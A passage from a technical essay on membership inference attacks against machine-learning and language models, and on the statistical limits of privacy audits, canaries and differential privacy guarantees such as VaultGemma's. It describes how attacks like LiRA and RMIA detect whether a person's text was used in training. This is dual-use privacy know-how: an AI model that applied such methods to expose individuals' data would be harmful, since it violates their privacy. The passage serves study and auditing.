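InfoRMIA's large gains probably come mostly from removing these ties. Brännvall notes that RMIA, when it only counts wins, is equivalent to an earlier attack that uses this same logarithm. InfoRMIA also barely changed the overall ranking of the CIFAR-10 images. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member (0.5 for a useless test), rose only from 0.8327 to 0.8330.

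Tao and Shokri also scored individual tokens in models fine-tuned on texts with invented personal details. Two of the ten texts with the highest membership scores contained no personal details, and personal tokens scored slightly lower on average than other tokens. A high score can therefore be good evidence that a text was in the training data without showing that the model has memorised anything private from it.

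BaVarIA, Brännvall's attack, is designed to estimate variances from a few comparison models. With eight models, only about four were trained on a given record. LiRA's standard version uses one variance for all records until there are 64 models, then switches to a separate variance for each record. BaVarIA starts from a common variance and moves gradually towards each record's own as evidence accumulates. It uses Bayesian inference only to estimate these variances, so it doesn't need a prior for whether the record was in the training data.

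Brännvall also shows that LiRA and RMIA belong to one family of attacks, in which RMIA estimates the fewest quantities for each record and LiRA the most. The simpler attacks did better with few comparison models, but the more complex ones overtook them somewhere between 32 and 64 models. In four tests on models trained with differential privacy (ε between 5.7 and 8.9), every attack scored within half a percentage point of guessing. None of these experiments used language models.

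Niu and colleagues combine LiRA's ratio with RMIA's comparisons. For each comparison, they calculate how often two non-members would differ by at least the observed amount, then combine the results so that a few very strong comparisons count for more than many weak ones. The method includes a formula for the threshold, so an auditor can set it without a separate set of known non-members. In their experiments, the formula kept false alarms at or below the intended rate.

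Their gains of 23% to 28% at zero false alarms are relative, and amount to between 0.6 and 2.8 percentage points. The results also varied by up to 3 points from one target model to another. When a test catches some members with no false alarms, the test set was too small to contain a false alarm, so the result doesn't imply an infinite likelihood ratio. If a test flags none of 25,000 non-members, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 8,000. If it also catches 3.4% of members, the data would support a likelihood ratio of about 280.

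The attacks are better at ranking records than at proving membership. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, drops from near-perfect to much lower when the developer has taken ordinary steps against overfitting, the attacker sets the threshold using only the comparison models, and members are rare. The scores still rank records usefully, but the ranking is least stable among the highest-scoring records, where an auditor would look for people to name.

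### Limits on any attack

Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, apply Shannon's measure to membership. Their leakage is the mutual information between the membership bit X and the weights θ, for an attacker who already knows the record r. If P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of the weights with and without the record, they show that

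I(X; θ | r) ≤ K / 4, where K = E[D(P₁ ‖ P₀) + D(P₀ ‖ P₁)]

D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of P when P is true. K therefore averages the log-likelihood ratio that LiRA estimates for a single model, and E then averages over records.

They then state that any attacker's probability of being right is at most ½√K. This can't be correct as printed, because K is zero for a model that reveals nothing, and a coin toss would still be right half the time. Their proof limits the attacker's advantage over guessing to ½√K. With even priors, that advantage is twice the probability of being right, minus 1, so the probability is at most ½ + ¼√K.

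Farokhi and Kaafar acknowledge that their measure is an average, so it can understate the risk to people who differ from the rest, on whom attacks work best. They found such outliers in their experiments on US census records and suggested that studying them would require a worst-case version of entropy.

They also prove that leakage tends to zero as the training set grows, but the proof assumes that the set of possible models stays fixed and that there is a single best model for the population. The result may not apply to language models trained on trillions of tokens, because developers usually build larger models when they have more data, and a neural network has many different sets of weights that work equally well.

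Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, limit the accuracy of every possible attack, however clever. With even priors and equally costly mistakes,

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½Δ

Δ is the largest difference any test could achieve between the share of members it catches and its false-alarm rate. The test that catches 5% of members with a 0.1% false-alarm rate proves that Δ is at least 0.049. To rule out better attacks, an auditor would need an upper limit on Δ, and that limit depends on the whole training procedure.

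An auditor can sometimes calculate this limit. If every record is one of 10,000 equally likely combinations of answers to a questionnaire, a model trained on a million such records has a Δ below 0.05, whatever the training method. For free text, there are so many possible values that the limit is uninformative. By contrast, Aubinais and colleagues prove that when a regression model fits its training data almost perfectly, an attacker can tell nearly every time whether a record was in that data by checking whether the model's error on it is tiny.

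Mutual information also limits Δ through Pinsker's inequality, but only loosely. If a model holds an average of 2 nats (2.9 bits) about each training record, the inequality allows Δ to be as high as 1, its maximum. Even a tight limit on Δ protects people only on average. A Δ of 0.049 still allows an attack that identifies 4.9% of members with certainty and never flags a non-member.

Aubinais and colleagues measure the training procedure rather than one finished model because, for a fixed training set, an attack program that contains a list of the members is always right. Asking how accurate an attack can be only makes sense if chance decides which records go into the training set.

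### Strong attacks on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier attacks on language models had failed because they used too few comparison models. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to a billion parameters, on web text and attacked them with LiRA, typically using 128 comparison models for each.

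When the models were trained on each text once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It reached 0.80 for a model trained on its data ten times. These results agree with the scaling law of Morris and colleagues, in which membership becomes harder to detect as the data outgrow the model's capacity.

Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 were in its training data. Half of all the texts were members, so even at the top of the ranking the likelihood ratio is only 713 / 287, or about 2.5. An observer who had thought membership 1% likely would raise that estimate to 2.4%. For many other texts, the membership prediction could change with the random order of the training data. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

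Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open billion-parameter language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the training chunks with new documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin toss. The institute's original model, trained without the new documents, served as a better reference model than any real attacker could have.

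The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen. One document from each pair was then inserted once into the training data. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more in probability than its partner, and the AUC was 0.767. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack caught only 3.8% of members. At that rate, 17% of flags would be correct if 5% of the tested documents were members, and fewer than 1% would be correct if 0.2% were members.

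Measured by equivocation, this attack would look more revealing than the one with a likelihood ratio of 50. Its AUC of 0.767 implies that an attacker with even priors and the best threshold would be right at least 65% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the attack therefore lowers equivocation by at least 0.07 bits, more than three times the other attack's 0.022 bits. Yet a flag at the strict threshold raises a 50% belief only to 79%, compared with 98% for the other attack. This is because most of the information comes from small changes in belief about many documents.

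Some documents are much more exposed than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers, again with 1% false alarms. Repetition also increased the share caught, from 14% of papers inserted twice to 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The repetition figures are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs and one or two non-members determined the threshold.

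The attacker's reference model makes a large difference. A model trained with the same recipe but with the data in a different order gave an AUC of 0.745, almost as high as the twin's. The published version from before the last stage of pretraining gave only 0.603, and no attack without a reference model scored above 0.57. Outsiders can obtain a close reference for OLMo because its data and recipe are public, but they can't for most commercial models.

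Fine-tuning data is easier to detect than pretraining data. Tao and Shokri tested InfoRMIA on a small language model fine-tuned once on news articles. It identified 12% of the training articles at a 0.1% false alarm rate, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 120. Ilić and colleagues' test on fine-tuned models reached a ratio of 140. The weak results for pretraining therefore shouldn't give much reassurance to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes.

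### When the test set does the work

Several earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks on large pretrained models. According to Hayes and colleagues, these studies used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. The two groups therefore differed in topic and vocabulary, like the books in Cebere and colleagues' example. In 2024, Das and colleagues trained simple classifiers that did not use the language model at all, and these beat the best published attacks on several of the same test sets.

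Other flaws are harder to notice. Tao and Shokri left ReCaLL, a well-known attack, out of their comparison because its implementation in a popular benchmark used some of the test set's non-members to calculate its scores. The implementation therefore relied on some of the membership labels that the attack was supposed to infer.

Even a nearly perfect reference model doesn't solve the problem if the non-members come from the wrong population. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers, and training on it made the model better at predicting other papers too. Papers they hadn't inserted gained 0.042 nats per token over the twin, and inserted papers gained only 0.023 more. An auditor using the twin as the reference would therefore report about 600 bits of memorisation for a 10,000-token paper that the model had never seen. The auditor could catch the mistake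 by comparing the paper with other unseen papers, but comparing it with unseen StackExchange posts, which gained much less, would make it look as if the model had trained on it.

A fair test therefore needs members and non-members that differ only by chance. Developers can arrange this before training by tossing a coin to decide whether to include each record. An outsider auditing a released model has to find non-members that resemble the record in question, and can rarely be certain that they do.

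### Who sets the prior?

The membership game uses an even prior by convention, to make experiments comparable. Farokhi and Kaafar instead use the share of the population that is in the training data as the prior, which suits training data drawn at random from a known list of people. Aubinais and colleagues note that the true share of non-members is usually unknown.

For a model trained on web text, the right prior depends on the record. If a developer says it used most of the public web, an observer may already be 90% sure that a popular page was in the data. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises this to 99.8%, which adds little to what the observer already believed. A private letter that leaked onto an obscure site might have a prior of one in 10,000, and the same flag would raise it only to about one in 200. A flag may therefore be weakest as evidence for the people whom disclosure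 would harm most.

An auditor can report only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own prior, but the ratio also depends on assumptions, especially about what non-members look like. With Banaei and colleagues' separate thresholds, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 52 for a StackExchange post and 5.5 for a scientific paper, so a single ratio for all documents would mislead people who wrote either kind.

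*A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the population model can matter. It studies attackers who see only published averages of a dataset and want to know whether a certain person is in it. Common attacks multiply the evidence from each attribute as if the attributes were independent. If ten columns of a table are copies of one another and each gives a ratio of 2, such an attack arrives at 2¹⁰, or 1,024, when the correct ratio is 2. Oakley and colleagues instead give the attacker a model of how the attributes depend on each other, and calculate the posterior odds from that. Their attack outperformed the common ones on five standard test populations. An attacker with a similar database, such as a tax office looking at census results, could build such a model, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on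 what other data the attacker has.

Readers may also mistake a likelihood ratio for a probability. They may take "fifty times as likely if the record was in the data" to mean "98% certain", which is true only if membership and non-membership were equally likely before the test. One remedy is to report the prior probability above which a flag makes membership more likely than not. This is 1 / (1 + Λ), where Λ is the likelihood ratio, so for a ratio of 50 it is 2%. It is 21% for the attack on OLMo with one threshold for all sources, and 29% for the 1,000 highest-scoring texts in Hayes and colleagues' experiment. Readers can then judge whether they had that much reason to suspect membership before the test.

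## Can an audit of one released model prove that little was revealed?

At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the attack by Ilić and colleagues caught 14.0% of a model's fine-tuning records, while earlier attacks caught 1.8%. An auditor who relied on the earlier attacks would have reported a likelihood ratio of 18 instead of 140, even though the model's weights already contained the evidence that the new attack uses. The new attack needs no extra training. For tokens that the model predicts wrongly, it checks whether the model still gives the correct token a higher probability than the original, untuned model does.

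### A failed attack sets no maximum

Every attack is a computation on the released model. Let X be the secret, Y the model and Z the attack's result, such as a membership score or an extracted phone number. Once Y is fixed, Z depends only on Y and perhaps on the attacker's own random numbers, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. There are two ways to divide up the information that Y and Z together carry about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

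The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right is never negative, so

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The data-processing inequality means that an attack can't extract more information about a phone number than the model holds. If an attack yields 3 bits, the model holds at least 3 bits. If it yields nothing, we learn only that the model holds at least zero bits, which is always true. The information the attack missed is I(X;Y|Z), where X is the number, Y is the model and Z is the attack's output. An auditor can't measure it without finding a better attack. For example, a model might give Alice's number only after one particular sentence from the letter that contained it, so an auditor could try a million other prompts and find nothing.

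In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, on emails from the energy company Enron, to which they had added artificial records. They then used the model to write 100,000 new emails. The new emails can't reveal more about the artificial records than the model does, and the leakage measured from them was much lower. But the amount depended on the attack. An existing attack counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the new emails. The researchers found far more leakage by training another model on those emails and checking whether it had become better at predicting the artificial records.

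The same asymmetry applies to differential privacy. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, explain that a mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε and an audit gives a lower one. Ignoring δ, an attack shows that

ε ≥ ln(share of members caught / false alarm rate)

For fine-tuning without privacy protection, this minimum was 2.9 with the earlier attacks and 4.9 with the new one, but the true value may be infinite.

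Even a successful attack proves something only if the counts are large enough. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of an attack that correctly flags a single record. Two more trials might produce one false alarm and one missed member, and the detection and false alarm rates would then be equal, which is no evidence. Auditors therefore calculate the minimum from the lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate that are reasonably compatible with their counts.

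### Why code lengths overstate uncertainty

An auditor could instead try to estimate the equivocation directly from the probabilities that the model gives to a text. Let p(x|y) be the true posterior for the secret and q(x|y) the probability that the auditor derives from the model. The average code length is

E[−log₂ q(X|Y)] = H(X|Y) + E[D(p ‖ q)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits. Since D is never negative, the code length is on average at least the true equivocation, and the two are equal only if the auditor's probabilities are exactly right. An auditor who reports the code length as the equivocation therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty, which makes the model look safer than it is.

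This estimate is still useful if the auditor knows H(X). Suppose a developer plants random four-digit numbers, each with 13.3 bits of entropy, in the training data. If the numbers take an average of 9 bits to encode with the trained model, the model has revealed at least 4.3 bits about each on average. Better prompts might reduce the 9 bits to 2, so the 4.3 bits is a minimum, like the result of any other attack.

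For real text, nobody knows H(X). The auditor has to estimate it with a reference model, whose code length is also too long on average. Morris and colleagues' estimate of memorised bits subtracts one code length from the other, so it equals the true leakage plus the reference model's excess minus the audited model's excess. In the earlier example of a letter, the code lengths were 300 and 260 bits and the estimate was 40. If these were averages over many such letters, the truth could be either of the following:

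| | Leakage overstated | Leakage understated |
|---|---|---|
| True uncertainty without the audited model | 250 bits | 290 bits |
| Code length under the reference model | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| True uncertainty with the audited model | 240 bits | 200 bits |
| Code length under the audited model | 260 bits | 260 bits |
| Estimated leakage | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| True leakage | 10 bits | 90 bits |

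In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) acknowledge that such a difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but still recommend it as an estimate. In a simulation where the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while the best of six methods designed to produce lower bounds gave 62. But when they paired sentences with unrelated translations, the estimate was −2.6 bits, though mutual information cannot be negative. An error of that size is harmless there because the right answer is obviously close to zero, but an auditor has no such check for a model trained on private letters.

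### How much a sample can establish

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit that applies to every method of estimation. Suppose a method produces a lower limit on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Then, with a probability of at least 96%, the limit it produces from N samples is no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

An auditor can certify at most 27 bits with a thousand samples and 47 bits with a million. To certify the 704 bits in one of the random strings that Morris and colleagues used, an auditor would need about 10¹⁰⁵ samples.

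The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. Suppose an auditor draws a thousand texts and all of them are different. The source could have practically unlimited variety, but a source with only 100 million equally likely texts, or 26.6 bits of entropy, would also produce a thousand different texts more than 99% of the time. A lower limit on entropy that has to be valid for both sources can't go much above 26.6 bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same ceiling applies to any lower limit on mutual information.

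To show that little was revealed, an auditor needs a lower bound on the equivocation. The same restriction applies to this bound, because equivocation can't exceed entropy either. Even if 200 bits of uncertainty remain about a paragraph, an auditor with a thousand samples can't certify more than about 27 of them without further assumptions.

McAllester and Stratos add that a lower limit on entropy amounts to a proof that no better predictor can exist, and they compare it to proving "the non-existence of superintelligence". Someone who certifies that 200 bits remain is therefore making a claim about every possible method of predicting the text. That claim would have to hold against future methods too, because people can keep downloaded weights for decades.

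These restrictions apply to methods that assume nothing about the data. An audit that uses planted random numbers avoids them because the developer chose the numbers' distribution and knows its entropy exactly.

### One model among many possible ones

In these results, each sample pairs a secret with a model trained on data containing it. An outsider who wants to know about Alice's record has one model and doesn't know the secret, so even N = 1 overstates what they have. Equivocation is an average over all the models that training might have produced, and the outsider has seen only one.

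*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives the extreme example of a procedure that publishes all its data with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. Its ε is infinite, but if p is 1%, an auditor who runs it once will probably see nothing, and even the best method of guessing who was in the data is right only 50.5% of the time. An auditor who sees nothing will badly misjudge the procedure, but that release has revealed nothing about the people in the data. Whether the audit failed therefore depends on whether it was meant to assess the procedure or the release.

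A posterior applies to the actual release, so it is the more natural measure for auditing one model. However, computing it with Bayes' rule requires the probability that training would produce exactly these weights with Alice's record and without it. Training practically never produces the same weights twice, so nobody can estimate either probability by retraining and counting how often these weights appear. Attacks such as LiRA therefore compute a single score from the model and compare it with scores from many retrained models. By the data-processing inequality, the score is on average no more informative than the weights, and it may be much less so.

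The retraining is hard to avoid. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) points out that the false alarm rate is a probability over models trained without the record, and argues that many supposed proofs of membership are unsound because nobody sampled such models. Data chosen at random before the developer collected it is an exception. Suppose Alice puts a random number on her web page and keeps secret 999 others drawn in the same way. If the model never trained on her page, there is only a one in a thousand chance that the published number is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This is a valid false alarm rate for a single model, with no retraining. But Alice has to prepare the test before the training run, and if her number ranks in the middle, she still can't conclude that her page was left out.

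### What developers can test with planted records

Developers can run the same kind of test on a much larger scale, using planted records called canaries. In the classic version, a developer trains hundreds of models, some with a canary and some without, and counts how often an attack correctly identifies which models had the canary.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, reduce the number of models needed. In their example, an attacker guesses which of two records each of 200 models was trained on, and is right for 65 of the 100 models trained on one record and 75 of the 100 trained on the other. The researchers start with a standard prior for each of the two error rates, update both with the counts, and calculate the smallest ε compatible with each possible pair of rates. The resulting posterior gives a 90% probability that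 ε lies between 0.52 and 1.27. An older method, which calculates a separate interval for each error rate, gives a range from 0.30 to 1.49. For an attack that is right 60% of the time, the Bayesian method needs just over 500 samples to determine ε to within 0.15, compared with about 1,500 for the usual method.

The 1.27 limits only what this attack would show after unlimited trials, so another attack might show more. The prior is about the attack's error rates, so the result isn't a posterior risk for any person in the data.

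Steinke and colleagues need only one training run. They toss a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, train the model, and calculate a membership score for every canary. They guess that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not, and make no guess about the rest. With δ = 0, each guess can be right with a probability of at most

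e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

because the odds started out even and the model can multiply them by at most e^ε. Steinke and colleagues prove that this remains true for each canary in turn, even for someone who knows how the coins for the earlier canaries landed. The number of correct guesses is therefore no higher, in a statistical sense, than if each were an independent coin toss with this probability of success.

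At ε = 1.1, for instance, the limit is 75%. If 85 out of 100 guesses are right, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.25, since a result that high would occur only about 1% of the time at ε = 1.1. Even if all 100 are right, the minimum rises only to 3.5. A hundred guesses are too few to establish a higher success rate, so an audit this small can't reveal a larger ε, however much the model leaks.

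Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, which limits how much each record can influence a training step and then adds random noise. They had a proof that ε was at most 4, and their audit gave a lower bound of 1.8 when the attacker could see the weights after every step. The true value could be anywhere in between.

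Keinan and colleagues show that part of this gap can remain even with unlimited canaries and the best possible guesses. A one-run audit can miss leakage for three reasons:

- The procedure may expose only a few records. If it publishes one record at random, the developer can guess one coin correctly and learns nothing about the others.
- It may expose people only in rare runs, like the procedure that publishes everything or nothing.
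- The effects of different canaries may interfere with one another. In the earlier example of a procedure that publishes only whether a count is odd or even, a developer who has tossed a coin for every canary knows too little about the others to guess any of them.

They conclude that one-run audits test a weaker kind of privacy, which limits what a typical output reveals about the average record to someone with partial knowledge. Ordinary equivocation has largely the same weaknesses. An audit with a reassuring result can still miss a few exposed people, even though it reports that result as a lower bound on ε, a worst-case quantity. Keinan and colleagues found that interference between records was the main remaining obstacle for DP-SGD, which adds up the effects of many records in every step.

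Recent research has tried to find canaries that leave clearer traces. In experiments on image models, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports higher minimums from optimised canaries when the privacy protection is weak, but less consistent gains at ε = 1. A newer statistical procedure also gave consistently higher minimums than Steinke and colleagues' original one. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes a way to choose canaries that interfere less with one another, which improves the results. However, one-run audits still detect less than audits with many runs, and the researchers don't know whether better canaries could close the gap.

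Mitchell and colleagues found that the choice of canaries matters for language models too. They made canaries by asking a model to write emails with its randomness turned up, which made the text odd but still like an email. They planted 3,000 of these and kept another 3,000 as controls. They measured leakage by μ, the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as the planted canaries and the controls. An attacker can only guess at μ = 0, but at μ = 1.35 can catch 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the controls.

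In some experiments with private training, the new canaries leaked even though every other type gave a μ below 1.35, which the researchers considered insignificant. An auditor who used only the other types would have passed the same training method. The best canaries also depended on the attack, as very random emails were easiest to recognise as members of the training data, while moderately random ones were easiest to reconstruct. Mitchell and colleagues write that low measured leakage is a "necessary but often insufficient condition" for calling a model private.

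Their main results come from canaries that each appeared ten times and together replaced 6.4% of the training emails. These results show what happens to text repeated ten times, which may be more exposed than an email that appears once. The researchers do recommend planting canaries in the same run that produces the final model, so that the audit measures the model people will actually use instead of a similar one.

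### What an outsider lacks

An outsider can't randomise the training data and usually can't retrain the model. At best, they have some texts that were probably in the data and others that probably were not.

Cebere and colleagues try to make do with this. For a text x, they separate the log-odds of membership into two parts:

ln [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] + ln [P(model | x was in the data) / P(model | x was not)]

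Here π(x) is the probability that x is a member, judged from the text alone. The first part comes from differences between the two groups of texts, such as newer vocabulary, and only the second comes from the model. Suppose the vocabulary alone makes a text 80% likely to be a member. A model with an ε of 1 could raise this to 92%, so an attacker who is right about such texts 90% of the time hasn't shown that ε is above 1.

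To correct for this, they train a separate classifier to estimate π(x) without using the audited model. They then randomly discard correct guesses about texts that were easy to classify anyway. One version keeps every guess about a text with π(x) = 50%, a quarter of those at 80%, and about one in a hundred at 99%.

The researchers tested the method on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, with passages written by another model as the non-members. The table gives the lower limits on μ. The corrected limits are shown as ranges because the researchers used six classifiers.

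| Passes through the training data | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The uncorrected figures are far too high to be valid minimums, but the corrected ones still show leakage growing as training continues. The corrected figures are valid only if the classifiers found all the relevant differences between the groups. If they missed any, even the corrected minimums may be too high. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier so that others can try to beat it, but they admit that if no one does, that still doesn't prove it found all the differences.

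The method fails if the groups are too different. When the researchers compared Enron emails with emails from a spam collection, classifiers could tell them apart almost perfectly without consulting the audited model, and the corrected minimum for leakage was zero. The audit couldn't measure the leakage, so the zero doesn't show that there was none. The researchers also prove that no method can work if the two groups don't overlap at all.

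An outsider's audit can also miss leakage because the members and non-members it compares are too similar. Some collections of wildlife photographs contain many nearly identical pictures of the same animal. If one picture is in the training data and the next is treated as a non-member, a model that has memorised the first will respond to both in much the same way, and the attack will find no difference. A developer who knows in advance which non-members an auditor will use can cause the same failure by training on them.

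Cebere and colleagues also mention audits that use identifiers such as cryptographic hashes, which are long, random-looking strings that often occur in web text and code. An outsider can generate new hashes that differ only by chance from those in the training data, so the existing hashes serve as canaries that nobody had to plant. But how well a model memorizes hashes may be a poor guide to how well it memorizes medical histories, which are more predictable and may appear in several versions.

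### An upper limit from private training

To guarantee a maximum leakage, developers have to limit it during training. Google's researchers did this for *VaultGemma* with DP-SGD. In each of 100,000 steps, they drew a random batch of about 518,000 sequences and calculated how each sequence would change the weights. They shortened any change that exceeded a fixed length, added up the changes, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times that length. The data contained some 13 billion sequences, so each had about a one in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. The proof combines the effects of the noise and the random selection over all the steps to give the ε of at most 2.0 per sequence mentioned earlier.

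If an observer starts out 50% sure that a certain sequence was in the data, the posterior must therefore stay between 12% and 88%, apart from the rare failures that δ allows. The entropy of such a posterior is at least 0.53 bits. This sets a lower limit on equivocation, which no attack could do. It also solves most of the single-model problem, because the limit holds for nearly every model that training could have produced, very probably including the one Google released.

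Private training can also limit how well attackers guess other secrets. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses the privacy guarantee to limit the mutual information, and applies Fano's inequality to limit the attacker's success. In one test, the researchers privately fine-tuned GPT-2 on a sentence about a credit card number, with a random token in place of the number. At a privacy parameter of 6, the proven limit on the attacker's advantage over guessing was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actual attack achieved much less. A gap like this could mean that the limit is too loose or that the attack is too weak, though the researchers suspect the limit here.

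Outsiders can't tell from VaultGemma's weights whether Google added the noise that its privacy guarantee requires, but an audit could show that the guarantee doesn't hold. Suppose an attack reliably identified 5% of the training sequences while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other sequences. The guarantee allows it to identify at most 0.74% at that false-alarm rate, so there would have to be an error in the proof or the code. *Debugging Differential Privacy* used this kind of audit to expose a flawed algorithm. To do the same for VaultGemma, an outsider would need sequences known to be in its training data and comparable sequences known not to be. Google's own extraction test found no memorised text, which is consistent with the guarantee but couldn't have established it.

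The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Some documents appeared up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, though most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. With seven copies of a sequence, the general rule for groups allows a total ε of 14, which could change the odds by a factor of more than a million. The actual effect may be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a change that large.

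Using private training only for fine-tuning takes less effort, but the VaultGemma paper warns that it protects only the fine-tuning data, since the model may already have memorised personal details during pretraining. A hospital that privately fine-tunes an ordinary model on its notes can therefore promise its patients a limit on what the model reveals from those notes, but it can't promise the same to people whose web pages the original developer used.

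VaultGemma's protection considerably reduced its accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 11% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and 6% for the older GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of factual statements in longer answers that were correct. On scientific topics, this share averaged 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Privacy may not account for the whole difference between the two Gemma models, because VaultGemma also used an older training recipe.

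## What would an audit have to report about a person rather than a text?

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English, but many people appear in more than one sequence. A teacher might be in the training data through her school's website, ten years of her own forum posts, a local news story and a former pupil's blog. She may not know that some of these texts exist, let alone that a developer has collected them. European regulators warn in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that scraping often happens without people being aware of it. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, coordinates the EU's national privacy authorities.)

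### Ten sequences and three releases

Suppose Alice's online diary fills ten sequences, and an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that it was in VaultGemma's training data. An ε of 2 would keep the observer's posterior below about 7% if the diary filled only one sequence, but the limit is much weaker for ten. Removing the diary one sequence at a time takes ten steps, and each step can change the probability of a given model by a factor of up to e², so all ten can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

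| Sequences | Combined ε | Highest posterior from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.99998% |

The allowance for failure grows too. Each step adds its own δ, and the later steps multiply what has already accumulated, so for k sequences the total is

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ rises to about 0.8% for ten sequences. For thirteen it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out any level of exposure. Alice's real exposure is probably far smaller than these maximums.

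New versions of a model have a similar effect. If a developer trains three models on the same data, each with an ε of 2, the total is 6 for someone with one sequence and 60 for someone with ten.

A clinic can deal with this because it files its notes by patient. It could use at most ten notes from each patient and train with an ε of 0.2 per note, which gives each patient a total of 2. It could also treat a patient's whole file as one record and limit the file's effect on each training step. A developer who scrapes the web has no patient numbers, and can't rely on names instead because thousands of people can share a name and one person may write under several.

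Even a limit that covers a person's whole file misses information about them in other people's files. A son's notes may record that his mother has Huntington's disease, an inherited condition. Genetic data pose the same problem. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping a dataset away from a patient's relatives doesn't stop someone from using the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient.

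### Adding up bits across texts

Equivocation has an exact rule for combining texts, called the chain rule. If X₁ and X₂ are two notes about Alice and Y is the model, then

H(X₁, X₂ | Y) = H(X₁ | Y) + H(X₂ | X₁, Y)

The uncertainty about both notes is the uncertainty about the first, plus whatever uncertainty about the second remains for someone who knows the first. The leaked information follows the same pattern:

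I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

An auditor who scores each note separately and adds the results uses I(X₂; Y) in place of the last term, so the total can be too low or too high.

Suppose Alice took part in a drug trial. One note says whether she was in group A or group B, and another says which group received the drug. Both facts are as random as coin tosses. The model has retained only that Alice received the drug. This reveals nothing about either note alone, since she could have been in either group and either group could have received the drug, so an audit that scores each note separately would give both a zero. But the uncertainty about the two notes together has fallen from 2 bits to 1, because the model reveals whether Alice received the drug, which is the fact she is most likely to care about.

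Adding the scores of separate texts gives too high a total when the texts repeat each other. If ten letters contain the same phone number and the model has memorised 21.25 bits of it, the letters' scores add up to 212.5 bits, although the phone number has only 23.25 bits of entropy.

Repetition can also hide a leak. Suppose all twelve of a patient's notes mention epilepsy, and an auditor tests each note by retraining the model without it. The other eleven notes still contain the diagnosis, so the model's answers barely change and all twelve notes appear safe. To find the leak, the auditor has to remove everything about the patient at once.

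### Can people choose their own limits?

Some people write more than others, and some care more about privacy, so a developer might let each contributor choose an ε. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of doing this, which is to use cautious people's data less often in training.

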